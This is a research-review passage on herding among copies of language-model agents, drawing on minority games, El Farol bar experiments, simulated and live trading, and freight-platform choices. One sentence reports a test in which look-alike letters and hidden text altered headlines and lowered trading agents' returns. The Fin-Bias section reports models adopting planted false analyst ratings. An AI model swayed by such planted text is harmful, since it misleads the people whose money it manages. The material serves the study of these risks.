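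They compared the result with a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A score of 0 means the players did as well as in the equilibrium, +1 means they reached the best joint outcome, and −1 means they reached the worst.

When two players gain by choosing differently, both choose at random in the equilibrium used for comparison. Copies can therefore score 0 by stating the right probabilities, without drawing a random number. But Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 2 9B all scored below −0.5, which means both copies usually put most of their probability on the same option. These models had trouble choosing a strategy, not only carrying out a random one.

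GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the same kind of game. Two copies with identical prompts could not score this high with two options, because they would choose independently with the same probabilities and so match at least half of the time. Sinishaw and colleagues ran the two instances as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have helped them pick different options.

Labels like these do not always help. In one task in *Theory of Scene* (2026), an agent obtains a target only if no other agent picks it. At a temperature of 0, copies with identical prompts never completed the task, and neither did copies with the public roles of Leader and Follower. Copies did better when each first predicted which targets the others would choose, since even imperfect predictions could lead them to different targets.

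Larger groups did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested 11 open-weight models in games between two teams of two or three agents. In one game, payoffs fell as more agents used the same resource. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 and Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.49, but eight of the other models scored below 0. With three options, even the two best models scored slightly below 0. The researchers did not test GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.5 Flash in teams because of the cost.

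These games also show shared response, because each player chooses once and never sees the others' choices. Sinishaw and colleagues report scores but not the distribution of M.

### A minority game with 11 agents

Copies that play repeatedly have more information, because each can see its own record and which side won each of the last three rounds. Chong and colleagues tested whether this helps them spread out in a minority game with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

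The prompt gave the rules and the number of players, but not which models they used. Each agent wrote up to three sentences of reasoning before choosing a side. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers discarded the first 50.

They wanted to know how much a better model is worth when many competitors use it too. To derive a prediction, suppose that after a certain history, the Flash-Lite agents lean towards buying. Two numbers describe the agents:

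- ε measures how predictable the Flash-Lite agents are. Each of them buys with probability ½ + ε.
- q measures how reliably the Pro agents bet against that lean. Each of them sells with probability q.

The average choice is then 2ε for a Flash-Lite agent and −(2q − 1) for a Pro agent. If Pro agents make up a share f of the population, the expected value of M is

M = 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While M is positive, sellers are in the minority, so most Pro agents win. When M is negative, sellers are in the majority and most Pro agents lose. Setting M to zero gives the critical share:

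f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

For example, if ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the critical share is 0.25. The table shows what happens below and above that share in a population of 1,000.

| Pro agents | Buyers among Flash-Lite agents | Buyers among Pro agents | All buyers | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 540 | 20 | 560 | Sellers |
| 250 | 450 | 50 | 500 | Neither |
| 500 | 300 | 100 | 400 | Buyers |

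The last row assumes that Pro agents keep following the same rule even when there are too many of them, which Chong and colleagues call herding. In a large population, herding makes a Pro agent score 0.8 points per round more than a Flash-Lite agent until the share of Pro agents passes 25%, and 0.8 points less after that.

Pro agents can instead share, dividing themselves between the two sides so that as many of them win as the game allows. When there are 500 Pro agents, 200 Flash-Lite agents already sell. Just under 300 Pro agents can join them and win, while the remaining Pro agents buy and lose. Pro agents then gain 0.2 points per round on average and Flash-Lite agents lose 0.2, so Pro's advantage is 0.4. In general, the advantage beyond the critical share is 2ε/f, which shrinks as more agents adopt Pro but never turns negative.

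To make predictions for the real models, Chong and colleagues estimated ε from a population with only Flash-Lite agents and q from one with a single Pro agent. They obtained ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, which puts the critical share at 0.14.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Measured advantage | Predicted by herding | Predicted by sharing | Volatility | Correlation between Pro agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
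| 0 | – | – | – | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.89 | – |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 11 | – | – | – | 2.59 | 0.16 |

The results fit herding much better than sharing. The measured advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13, close to the predicted 0.14, but the prediction is so uncertain that any share from 0.07 to 0.25 would have fit it.

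A population of only Pro agents also did worse than one of only Flash-Lite agents. The Pro agents lost an average of 0.40 points per round, and the Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26. Eleven agents flipping fair coins would lose an average of 0.25, because the majority is always larger than the minority. Flash-Lite therefore did about as well as chance, and Pro, the stronger model, did clearly worse.

### Whether the stronger model reads the crowd

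Six Pro agents would lose to five Flash-Lite agents even if their shared rule were unrelated to Flash-Lite's lean, because six agents that usually agree are a majority of the 11 whichever side they take. Chong and colleagues calculated that such a rule would give six Pro agents an advantage of −0.28, almost the same as the −0.30 predicted for agents that bet against the lean.

The two explanations make the most different predictions when there is only one Pro agent. An agent that bets against the crowd should have an advantage of +0.10, and one whose rule ignores the crowd should have an advantage of +0.01. The measured advantage was +0.11, but its standard error of 0.13 is too large to distinguish between the two explanations.

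The individual choices are also ambiguous about whether Pro agents bet against the crowd or ignored it. Pro agents chose the side opposite Flash-Lite's lean 54% of the time, compared with an expected 60% for agents that bet against the crowd and 50% for agents that ignored it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence of shared response, weak evidence that Pro avoids the crowd, and no evidence of imitation. It had only one to three runs in each condition and used one pair of models and one prompt.

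Chong and colleagues report the volatility but not the distribution of M, and its shape cannot be inferred from the averages. In this game, the average loss per agent equals the average size of M. With a correlation of 0.16 among 11 copies, that average would be 0.42 if every history gave the copies a lean of either +0.4 or −0.4, and 0.41 if the leans formed one broad peak around zero. The measured value of 0.40 came from only 100 rounds, so it is consistent with either distribution.

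### How much randomness the copies would need

Copies that follow the same rule could avoid crowding by sometimes ignoring it. Suppose each Pro agent replaces its choice with a private coin flip with probability r. Its average choice shrinks from −(2q − 1) to −(1 − r)(2q − 1), and the Pro agents stay on the winning side as long as

r > 1 − 2ε(1 − f) / [(2q − 1)f]

With ε = 0.1, q = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the right side is 1 − 0.1/0.3, or about 0.67. If each Pro agent flips a coin two thirds of the time, it sells with probability 0.6. In the population of 1,000, about 300 of the 500 Pro agents then sell, the same number as under perfect sharing.

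The required rate rises as more agents use the model:

| Share of agents using Pro | Coin-flip rate needed | Highest average gain for Pro agents |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.02 |

When nearly everybody uses the same model, its copies make a loss unless they almost always ignore its judgement. Ignoring it at a fixed rate does not solve the problem either. If every Pro agent flipped a coin two thirds of the time, the critical share would rise from 25% to 50%, but a lone Pro agent would gain only 0.2 points per round instead of 0.6.

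Chong and colleagues tested private randomness by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to every agent's prompt. Each agent could use its number in any way or ignore it.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Correlation without numbers | Correlation with numbers | Advantage without numbers | Advantage with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
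| 6 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

The numbers lowered the correlation at two of the three shares but did not restore Pro's advantage. The smaller loss with six Pro agents comes from a single run.

Few choices followed the numbers. An agent might use its number like a coin flip, choosing side A whenever the number was below one half. Pro's choices matched this rule 58% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, which suggests that about one choice in six followed the number. Flash-Lite agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations, but their choices matched the rule only 52% of the time.

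Even an operator who enforced the coin flips in software would need to know how many competitors use the same model, which may be hard to find out in a real market.

### Language models at the El Farol bar

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents had no assigned goal and received no points. The bar was comfortable when fewer than 12 agents were there, and those inside learned whether it was. Agents could message others nearby, and each kept its own written memory.

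In all ten runs, attendance rose and then settled slightly above 12. If we count agents inside the bar as +1 and those outside as −1, M settled slightly above +0.2. Agents inside the bar stayed where they were in 76.5% of their actions when it was comfortable but in only 42.4% when it was crowded. The agents that remained in a crowded bar had usually been there longer than those that left.

The agents may also have imitated one another, since they formed groups before entering and invited others to join them. But when the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", agents mostly went in alone, so part of the grouping probably came from associations with bars that all the copies share. We would need a version of the experiment without messages to tell how much imitation contributed.

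Takata and colleagues plot attendance over time but not the distribution of M. Since every run settled near the same level, the distribution probably has a single peak.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments with only three or four agents. The agents knew how many places there were and saw recent attendance. When four agents competed for two places, larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin flip would exceed it in 31%.

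Model size may not have caused the difference, because the runs also varied in other ways, including the personalities the prompts gave the agents. Each size group included models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the experiment did not isolate the behavior of copies of one model.

The personalities had a large effect. In another set of runs, three agents with the same personality competed for one place. If each had flipped a coin, they would have exceeded the capacity in 50% of rounds.

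| Personality of all three agents | Rounds over capacity |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

The contrarian prompt told agents that they liked to do the opposite of what they expected most people to do, but the agents still crowded more than they would have by flipping coins. Telling every copy to avoid the crowd may not help if the copies all make the same wrong forecast.

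Despite this crowding, the correlations between agents were small, typically about 0.14 or less. The personality prompts made agents lean the same way in every round, and correlation does not detect a constant lean. For example, three optimists who each independently requested the place 80% of the time would exceed the capacity in about 90% of rounds. The results look more like a shared response to a prompt than imitation. Mori and Johnson report how often the agents exceeded the capacity, but not the distribution of M.

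### When making agents less alike backfires

The experiments with pairs suggest that mixing models reduces crowding, but the effect depends on how much of the resource is available. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that model diversity and reinforcement learning each increased overload when the resource was scarce, and helped reduce it to nearly zero when the resource was plentiful.

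A simple calculation shows how diversity could have opposite effects. It compares ten copies that always act together, requesting a resource every other round, with ten agents that each flip a coin to decide whether to request it.

| Places available | Overloaded rounds, copies moving together | Overloaded rounds, independent coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% |
| 8 | 50% | 1% |

With two places, an overload occurs even when agents split evenly between requesting and waiting. Copies that move together cause overloads less often, but the overloads are larger. An operator should therefore check whether an even split would be acceptable before trying to make agents choose more independently. When the resource is scarce, each agent also needs to request less often.

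### Showing agents what their peers did

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) studied how copies of one model respond when they can see one another's past choices. It used ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B in six games of 20 rounds each.

In the El Farol game, ten agents each chose whether to go to a bar or stay home. An agent who went earned 10 points if fewer than seven attended and lost 2 otherwise. Staying home always earned 1 point. Every agent learned the previous round's attendance, and the researchers could add links that each showed one agent what another had done. They varied the number of links from 0 to 90, which was enough for every agent to see every other agent's choice.

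The group's score fell from 192 with no links to 125 with all 90. This score is the group's total over 20 rounds, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The payoffs allow a comparison with simple alternatives:

| Behaviour | Group score |
|---|---|
| Six agents attend every round | 821 |
| Every agent flips a coin | 510 |
| Copies with no links | 192 |
| Everyone always stays home | 128 |
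| Copies with all 90 links | 125 |

The copies would have done much better by flipping coins, even before the researchers added any links. With all the links, they did slightly worse than if everyone had stayed home. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report a related failure in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

The group's score also depended on the arrangement of the links. With 40 links, the group scored 163 when a few well-connected agents acted as hubs, but only 110 when the links formed two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge.

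In this game, agents given the extra information reacted against their observed peers' choices rather than imitating them. Ilami and Heydari estimated that, other things being equal, an agent was about 10 percentage points less likely to go to the bar if all its observed peers had gone in the previous round than if they had all stayed home. The agents reacted even more strongly against what the rest of the group had done, probably because everyone could see the total attendance.

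The same model did imitate its peers in the other five games. Imitation was strongest in a stag hunt, where a risky option pays off only if all ten agents choose it. There, an agent was about 66 percentage points more likely to choose an option when all the peers it observed had chosen it than when none had. Whether a model follows or avoids the crowd can therefore depend on the payoffs.

In the El Farol results, agents react to one another without imitating, and they all respond to the same public attendance figure. Ilami and Heydari describe the attendance as "flapping", which suggests that it swings repeatedly between too many agents and too few. They chose the bar's capacity and the wording of the prompt partly to produce such swings, because in an earlier version every agent stayed home. They do not report the distribution of attendance.

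### Why some groups swing and others settle

Swings among agents that avoid the crowd last when μ(1 + β) > 2, where μ is the share of agents that reconsider in each round. These groups may have behaved differently partly because μ differed between them.

Ilami and Heydari's ten agents all chose simultaneously, so an avoidance strength above 1 would be enough to produce swings. The 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents that kept crowding onto one of two roads also chose simultaneously. Takata and colleagues' agents had to walk to the bar one square at a time, so only those near its edge could enter or leave at any step. If 5% of agents could change sides in one step, swings would require an avoidance strength above 39.

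This could explain why attendance settled in one El Farol experiment and swung in the other, but the experiments also used different models, prompts and payoffs. A direct test would keep these fixed and vary only the share of copies that choose at the same time.

Chong and colleagues recorded every agent's choice, as did Ilami and Heydari, so both groups could also look for two peaks by plotting the distribution of M, without making new model calls.

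## Experiments and evidence from markets and platforms

In a minority game, every choice counts equally, and the payoffs stay the same from round to round. In a market, agents also decide how much to trade, and each round of trading changes the price for the next agents. Platforms have limits too, such as how many customers a supplier can serve in a day.

### How a price changes the game

A moving price can stop agents from all making the same trade, even if none of them knows what the others are doing. Suppose 1,000 copies all believe that a share is worth $120 when its price is $100. All of them buy, so M is +1. Their orders push the price up towards $120, where buying is no longer profitable, and M falls back towards zero.

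The copies can also overshoot. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the price changes each round by δ times the average order. If every agent's order is λ times the gap between the value and the price, each round multiplies that gap by 1 − δλ. When δλ is 0.5, a gap of $20 shrinks to $10 and then $5. When δλ is above 2, the gap grows and changes sign every round, so the copies alternate between all buying and all selling. The same overcorrection causes swings among agents that avoid the crowd.

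Order sizes matter because M counts agents, while the price responds to the number of shares. If 60 agents each buy 10 shares and 40 agents each sell 20, M is +0.2, but sell orders exceed buy orders by 200 shares and the price falls.

Traders usually see the price more often than they see one another's choices. A rising price attracts trend-following agents but puts off agents that have their own estimate of the share's value. Copies of one model can therefore imitate the crowd or avoid it, depending on the information about value in their prompts.

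### Different models that trade alike

Ross and colleagues tested whether different models trade alike for reasons other than correcting the price. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how its trades responded to the gap and subtracted that response. They then correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

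The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability by people's votes in Chatbot Arena or by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Two models from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies.

Both results are tentative. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect all six. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of these include only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out a sizeable effect of coming from the same company.

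Correlation between agents limits how much adding more of them can steady the market, just as it limits the effective number of agents in a crowd. If the leftover part of each agent's trades has variance s² and correlation ρ with that of every other agent, the variance of the average cannot fall below ρs², however many agents there are. In Ross and colleagues' data, s² was 0.021 and this limit, which they call a floor, was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. The table shows predictions based on these figures.

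| Number of models | Variance if models were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.010 |

However many models of this kind trade, their average is about as noisy as that of two independent ones.

The correlation here is between different models, not between copies. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's answers over five calls, which removes much of the sampling randomness that makes copies differ. In their framework, copies share whatever affects all models as well as any tendencies specific to their own model, so we would expect copies to be more alike than different models are under the same conditions. An experimenter would have to correlate single trades by copies to measure how much more alike they are.

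### When agreement helps and when it does harm

Ross and colleagues did use copies when they simulated whole markets. Each market contained copies of one model and a varying proportion of noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. Every agent saw a noisy estimate of that value.

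For all three models tested, prices followed the true value more closely as the model's share of the market grew. When no noise traders remained, pricing errors were smallest with the models that reacted most strongly to mispricing.

| Model | Shares ordered per $1 of mispricing | Average remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

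Here herding improved the price, because the copies all bought when the share was too cheap. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar result in a type of experiment where people have often produced bubbles and crashes. Prices in markets of language models typically settled near the share's true value, and the agents' final portfolio values varied less than people's did.

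The benefit disappeared when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. When the comments were generic and mixed, all three models still priced the share better than noise traders did.

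The misleading comments led agents with good information to make bad trades. For example, if the estimate is $120 and the price is $100, an agent that believes the comments values the share at $92 to $96, so it sells when it should buy. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction under misleading comments, compared with 100% under mixed comments. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini were 54% and 68%.

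M alone would not reveal this failure. If every copy valued the share at $94, they would all sell until the price reached $94 and then have no reason to trade. M would return to about zero while the price stayed $26 too low. An observer therefore has to compare the price with the share's true value as well as count buyers and sellers.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test in which researchers used look-alike letters and hidden text to alter headlines on a single day. The changes lowered trading agents' annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average.

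Copies' past trades can also give them a shared reason to sell. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language models' decisions to sell depended on the price they had paid, as people's often do. If many copies bought at the same price, they might therefore sell at the same time.

### The Federal Reserve experiments

Agents in the simulations above have little private information because they see much the same data. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) studied how language models behave when each has a private clue about an asset's value. They use "herding" narrowly, to mean ignoring that clue to follow other traders.

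Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. It works as follows:

1. A computer sets the value of an asset at either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders do not know which.
2. Each of eight traders says whether they would buy, sell or do nothing if they received a white signal, and what they would do if they received a blue one. White is more likely when the value is 100 and blue when it is 0, and each signal is right 70% of the time.
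3. The computer picks one trader, draws a signal and carries out that trader's choice.
4. Everyone sees the trade. The price, which starts at 50, rises after a purchase and falls after a sale.
5. The process repeats until all eight have traded.

In the first version, the price fully reflects what each trade reveals. One purchase raises it from 50 to 70, and a second raises it to 84. A trader does best by always following their own signal.

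In the second version, the market maker who sets the price thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has real information. The price therefore moves slowly, reaching 54 after one purchase and 58 after two. Traders with a signal know that most of the others have information too. After two purchases, a trader with a blue signal should value the asset at about 69, and so can expect to profit by ignoring the signal and buying.

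Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table compares the average of the four models with the professionals.

| Behaviour | People, fast price | Models, fast price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both signals | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one signal, does nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
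| Makes the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Does nothing on either signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trades against both signals | 3% | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |

The models never followed the crowd against their own signal. When the price adjusted slowly, this cost them money, because following the crowd would have been the better choice in 37% of decisions.

Their written reasoning helps explain why. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the model calculated the asset's value from its own signal alone, which gives 70 for white and 30 for blue. It considered the trend or earlier trades in only 10% to 24% of explanations, depending on the version.

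This mistake can make copies trade against the crowd. If two purchases have raised the price to 84, an agent that ignores past trades values the asset at no more than 70, so it sells regardless of its signal. With the fast price, every trade in which a model disregarded its signal went against the majority in this way. A population of such copies would tend to push the price back towards 50, even when the earlier buyers were right.

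The result depends on each agent having its own signal. If 1,000 copies receive independent signals about an asset worth 100 and follow them, about 700 will buy. If they all receive the same signal and follow it, all 1,000 will make the same trade. Hansen and Lee did not study the case of a shared signal, and they treat the risk of many traders using similar models as a separate concern.

In one variation, red meant that the asset was probably valuable and green that it was probably worthless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded against its signals in every decision, which shows how copies could all make the same mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as it had without this change, so a better model may avoid this error.

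Instructions can also make the models herd. In one version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee told the models in the prompt when following the crowd was the best choice. With the slow price, the models then followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Operators who want higher profits may therefore have reason to encourage imitation. Changing the temperature had only a minor effect.

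The four models are now old, and they differed a lot. With the fast price, Llama 3 followed both signals 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% of the time, so an average across models does not predict how copies of any one of them will behave.

Investors have a stronger reason to follow the crowd when heavy withdrawals from a fund reduce what is left for those who stay. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared AI investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. The language models formed different beliefs, which weakened their coordination. Q-learning agents coordinated well but withdrew too often when there was a risk of default.

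### Copying an analyst

Language models are much more likely to follow an opinion when it appears in the text they are analysing. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each about 4,000 tokens long. The first sentence of every report gave the analyst's rating, which was bullish, neutral or bearish. They asked models for their own rating after showing them the original report, the report without its first sentence, or the report with a false rating in that sentence.

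| Model | Agrees with analyst, rating hidden | Agrees with analyst, rating shown | Agrees with false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 95% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 96% | 49% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 88% | 98% | 11% |

A model could agree with a false rating without copying it. When GPT-5 could not see the analyst's rating, it disagreed with the analyst on 13% of reports, so its own view could have matched the false rating at most that often. It agreed with the false rating on 34% of reports, which suggests that it changed its answer on at least a fifth of them. Gemma 7B agreed with the false rating on 11% of reports, no more often than the 12% on which it disagreed with the analyst when the rating was hidden, so its results provide no clear evidence of copying.

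The ratings predicted future returns poorly. When Hu and Zhao classified shares by their later performance, about 30% were bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. Analysts were right 33% of the time, less often than if they had always answered "neutral". Removing sentences with strong opinions slightly improved most models' accuracy.

These findings are compatible with the Federal Reserve experiments. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a signal with a stated accuracy, so a simple calculation produced an answer, but to learn from the other traders, a model had to work out what their trades implied. In *Fin-Bias*, the evidence was a long report with no stated probabilities, while the analyst's opinion was a single word that needed no interpretation. The studies also used different models, so a direct comparison would require testing the same model on both tasks.

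When copies of one model all follow the same analyst's rating, each copy is imitating the analyst and not the other copies, so the population's behavior is a shared response to the rating.

We cannot tell from these data how a population of copies would split on a particular report. GPT-5's 34% could mean that nearly all copies would accept the false rating on about a third of reports, or that about a third of copies would accept it on every report. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to call the model many times on the same report.

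### Copies trading at live prices

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate imitation from shared response. In October 2026, 200 agents traded at live US stock prices. They ran on four models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol), with five groups of ten agents for each model. One of each model's groups was isolated, and agents in the other four could read posts or notes by members of their own group.

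Each agent managed a simulated account of $100,000 for seven trading days. The agents' orders did not affect real prices, so isolated agents could not influence one another even through the market. Any agreement among them came from their shared model, instructions, news and research tools.

Shared response alone was enough to make every copy of Opus buy the same stock. All 50 agents, including the ten isolated ones, bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, and 46 did so on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second.

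Communication increased agreement for some models. Fayaz and colleagues measured the share of two accounts' money that was in the same investments, excluding a fund that tracks the US market. For DeepSeek, this share averaged 14% in the isolated group and 30–40% in the communicating groups. For Grok, it averaged 8% in the isolated group and 20–44% in the three groups with message boards. Opus showed no consistent increase, and Sol kept most of its money in the market fund.

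The clearest difference was in selling. The table shows the share of sales made within 30 minutes of another group member's sale of the same stock.

| Model | Isolated group | Communicating groups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 53–91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 31% | 40–75% |
| Opus 5.5 | 53% | 62–71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 60–83% |

Each combination of model and type of communication had only one group, so some of these differences may come from a group's particular history. The researchers had a stronger test of immediate influence because agents started work each morning in a changing order, and only those that started late enough could see another agent's new post.

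Seeing a post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of eight or more words from it, a clear sign of copying. The estimated effect on making the same trade that morning was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 9.3, so the test found no clear sign that agents copied trades within hours.

Agents seem to have taken days to influence each other's decisions. One Opus agent posted a rule for selling half of its semiconductor fund if the fund fell behind the market by more than 2% in a day. By the start of the second trading day after the post, all ten members of its group had adopted the rule, while only one agent in the other Opus groups used it. Measuring the crowd response β from a single decision could miss this imitation, because agents that copy a rule today may all sell when its condition is met next week.

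Some agents used what they knew about the others to avoid herding. In one Grok group, at least five agents wrote that certain stocks were crowded or that they would not copy their peers, and the group's holdings overlapped only slightly more than those of the isolated group. Members of one Opus group chose different selling prices so that they would not all sell at once.

Fayaz and colleagues did not report the distribution of M, and seven days in one market would be too few to show whether a group had two stable outcomes. The experiment shows that an isolated group is essential, because without one, all of the agreement about TSMC might have looked like imitation.

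### Fifty shippers choose a carrier

On a freight platform, shippers choose carriers to transport their goods. Each carrier has a limited number of trucks, so shippers who prefer the same carrier compete for its trucks. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 AI shippers that chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days.

Each shipper saw the carriers' prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialties, then ranked three carriers. The load went to the highest-ranked one with room. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded capacity and lowered them when they had spare capacity. In the main version, all the shippers used GPT-5.4 mini and almost the same prompt, though some prioritised cost and others reliability or another feature.

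Choices were highly concentrated on the first day, before the shippers had any history to learn from. The most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same favourite when the researchers gave them the same set of carriers. No shipper knew what the others were choosing, so the concentration came from shared response.

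Most of the concentration disappeared over the month. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day. By the end, their share was about 42% in a running record that gave recent days more weight. Random choices would have given them 18%.

Capacity limits caused most of the shift away from the first-day favourite. Shippers whose preferred carrier was full had to use others, including some that had no ratings yet. Rising prices sped up the shift. A carrier that receives requests for twice its capacity raises its price by 10% a day, which would triple the price in about 12 days. In one run, the first-day favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12%.

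When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust at a fifth of the normal speed, the favourite kept 41% of first choices on the second day instead of 23%. By day 30, its share was 15–17% at every speed tested. Slower price adjustment therefore prolonged the herding but did not make it permanent.

Ratings had no detectable effect on the final concentration, which was similar whether shippers saw ratings that updated after every delivery, ratings that never changed, or the carriers' true reliability. But reliability did not affect deliveries in this simulation, so shippers lost nothing by ignoring it. Ratings might matter more on a platform where unreliable carriers lose or delay goods.

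When the platform showed how much capacity each carrier had left, herding fell. The top three carriers' final share dropped from 46% to 29%, and the shippers' average gain more than doubled. The shippers chose one after another, and the capacity figures changed with each booking, so each shipper could avoid a crowd before adding to it. Under this condition, agents that avoid the crowd stay balanced however strongly they react.

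Dividing the shippers among the three models had no clear effect on concentration, as we would expect if the models share a favourite. Concentration fell for GPT and Gemini when each shipper saw only a random ten of the 20 carriers, which left fewer shippers with the favourite on their list. Claude's choices stayed dispersed at every list length.

Some runs ended with demand well spread out and others with most of it at a few carriers. This resembles a population with two stable outcomes, but each run had different carriers and loads, and Ezaki and colleagues attribute 76% of the variation in final concentration to differences between the markets. To look for a transition, they would have to run the same market many times and check whether its early history determines how concentrated demand becomes.

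The shippers were almost copies of one another, with the same prompt template and temperature. Real companies would have different contracts, instructions and software, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day concentration as a worst case.

### What real markets show

Traders in real markets already rely on AI, but there is little evidence about whether it makes their trades more alike. Cheng Qiang, an accounting professor at Singapore Management University, and colleagues studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. According to the university's description of the study, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during those outages.

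The fall in volume suggests that some traders depended on one AI service, but it does not show that they were on the same side. Volume would fall by the same amount whether the missing trades were all purchases started by ChatGPT users or half purchases and half sales. The traders in 2023 were also people consulting a chatbot, not autonomous copies of a model.

Outages could help answer the question about agents too. *AIDA* (2026) is a registry of 5,868 disruptions at 30 AI providers, built to test whether automated traders on blockchains need AI while they trade or only when developers write their code. A bot coded by an AI model may keep trading normally when that model is offline. Bots coded by the same model could still make similar trades, but they would not be copies of the model.

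Researchers could test for herding by comparing the imbalance between buying and selling during outages of the model's service with the imbalance at similar times when the service is working. If copies usually trade on the same side, the imbalance should be smaller when they are offline. The comparison would not show why they trade alike, and a long outage might affect traders in other ways.

Financial authorities have mostly issued warnings. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Hansen cites similar concerns from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In discussions held by the International Monetary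 Fund, herding was among the AI risks participants mentioned most often.

These statements describe what could happen and do not measure whether agents trade alike. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) notes that evidence on the problem remains scarce despite the regulators' warnings. In slides on the Federal Reserve experiments, Lee (2026) says that AI adoption is at an early stage and that its effects on whole markets have not yet appeared.

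The live trading data needed to test for herding among copies of one model are missing. To calculate M, a researcher would need to know which orders came from that model, across all the firms that use it. To separate imitation from shared response, the researcher would also need to know what each agent had read before it traded. Ordinary trading records show what someone ordered and when, but not the model or its prompt.

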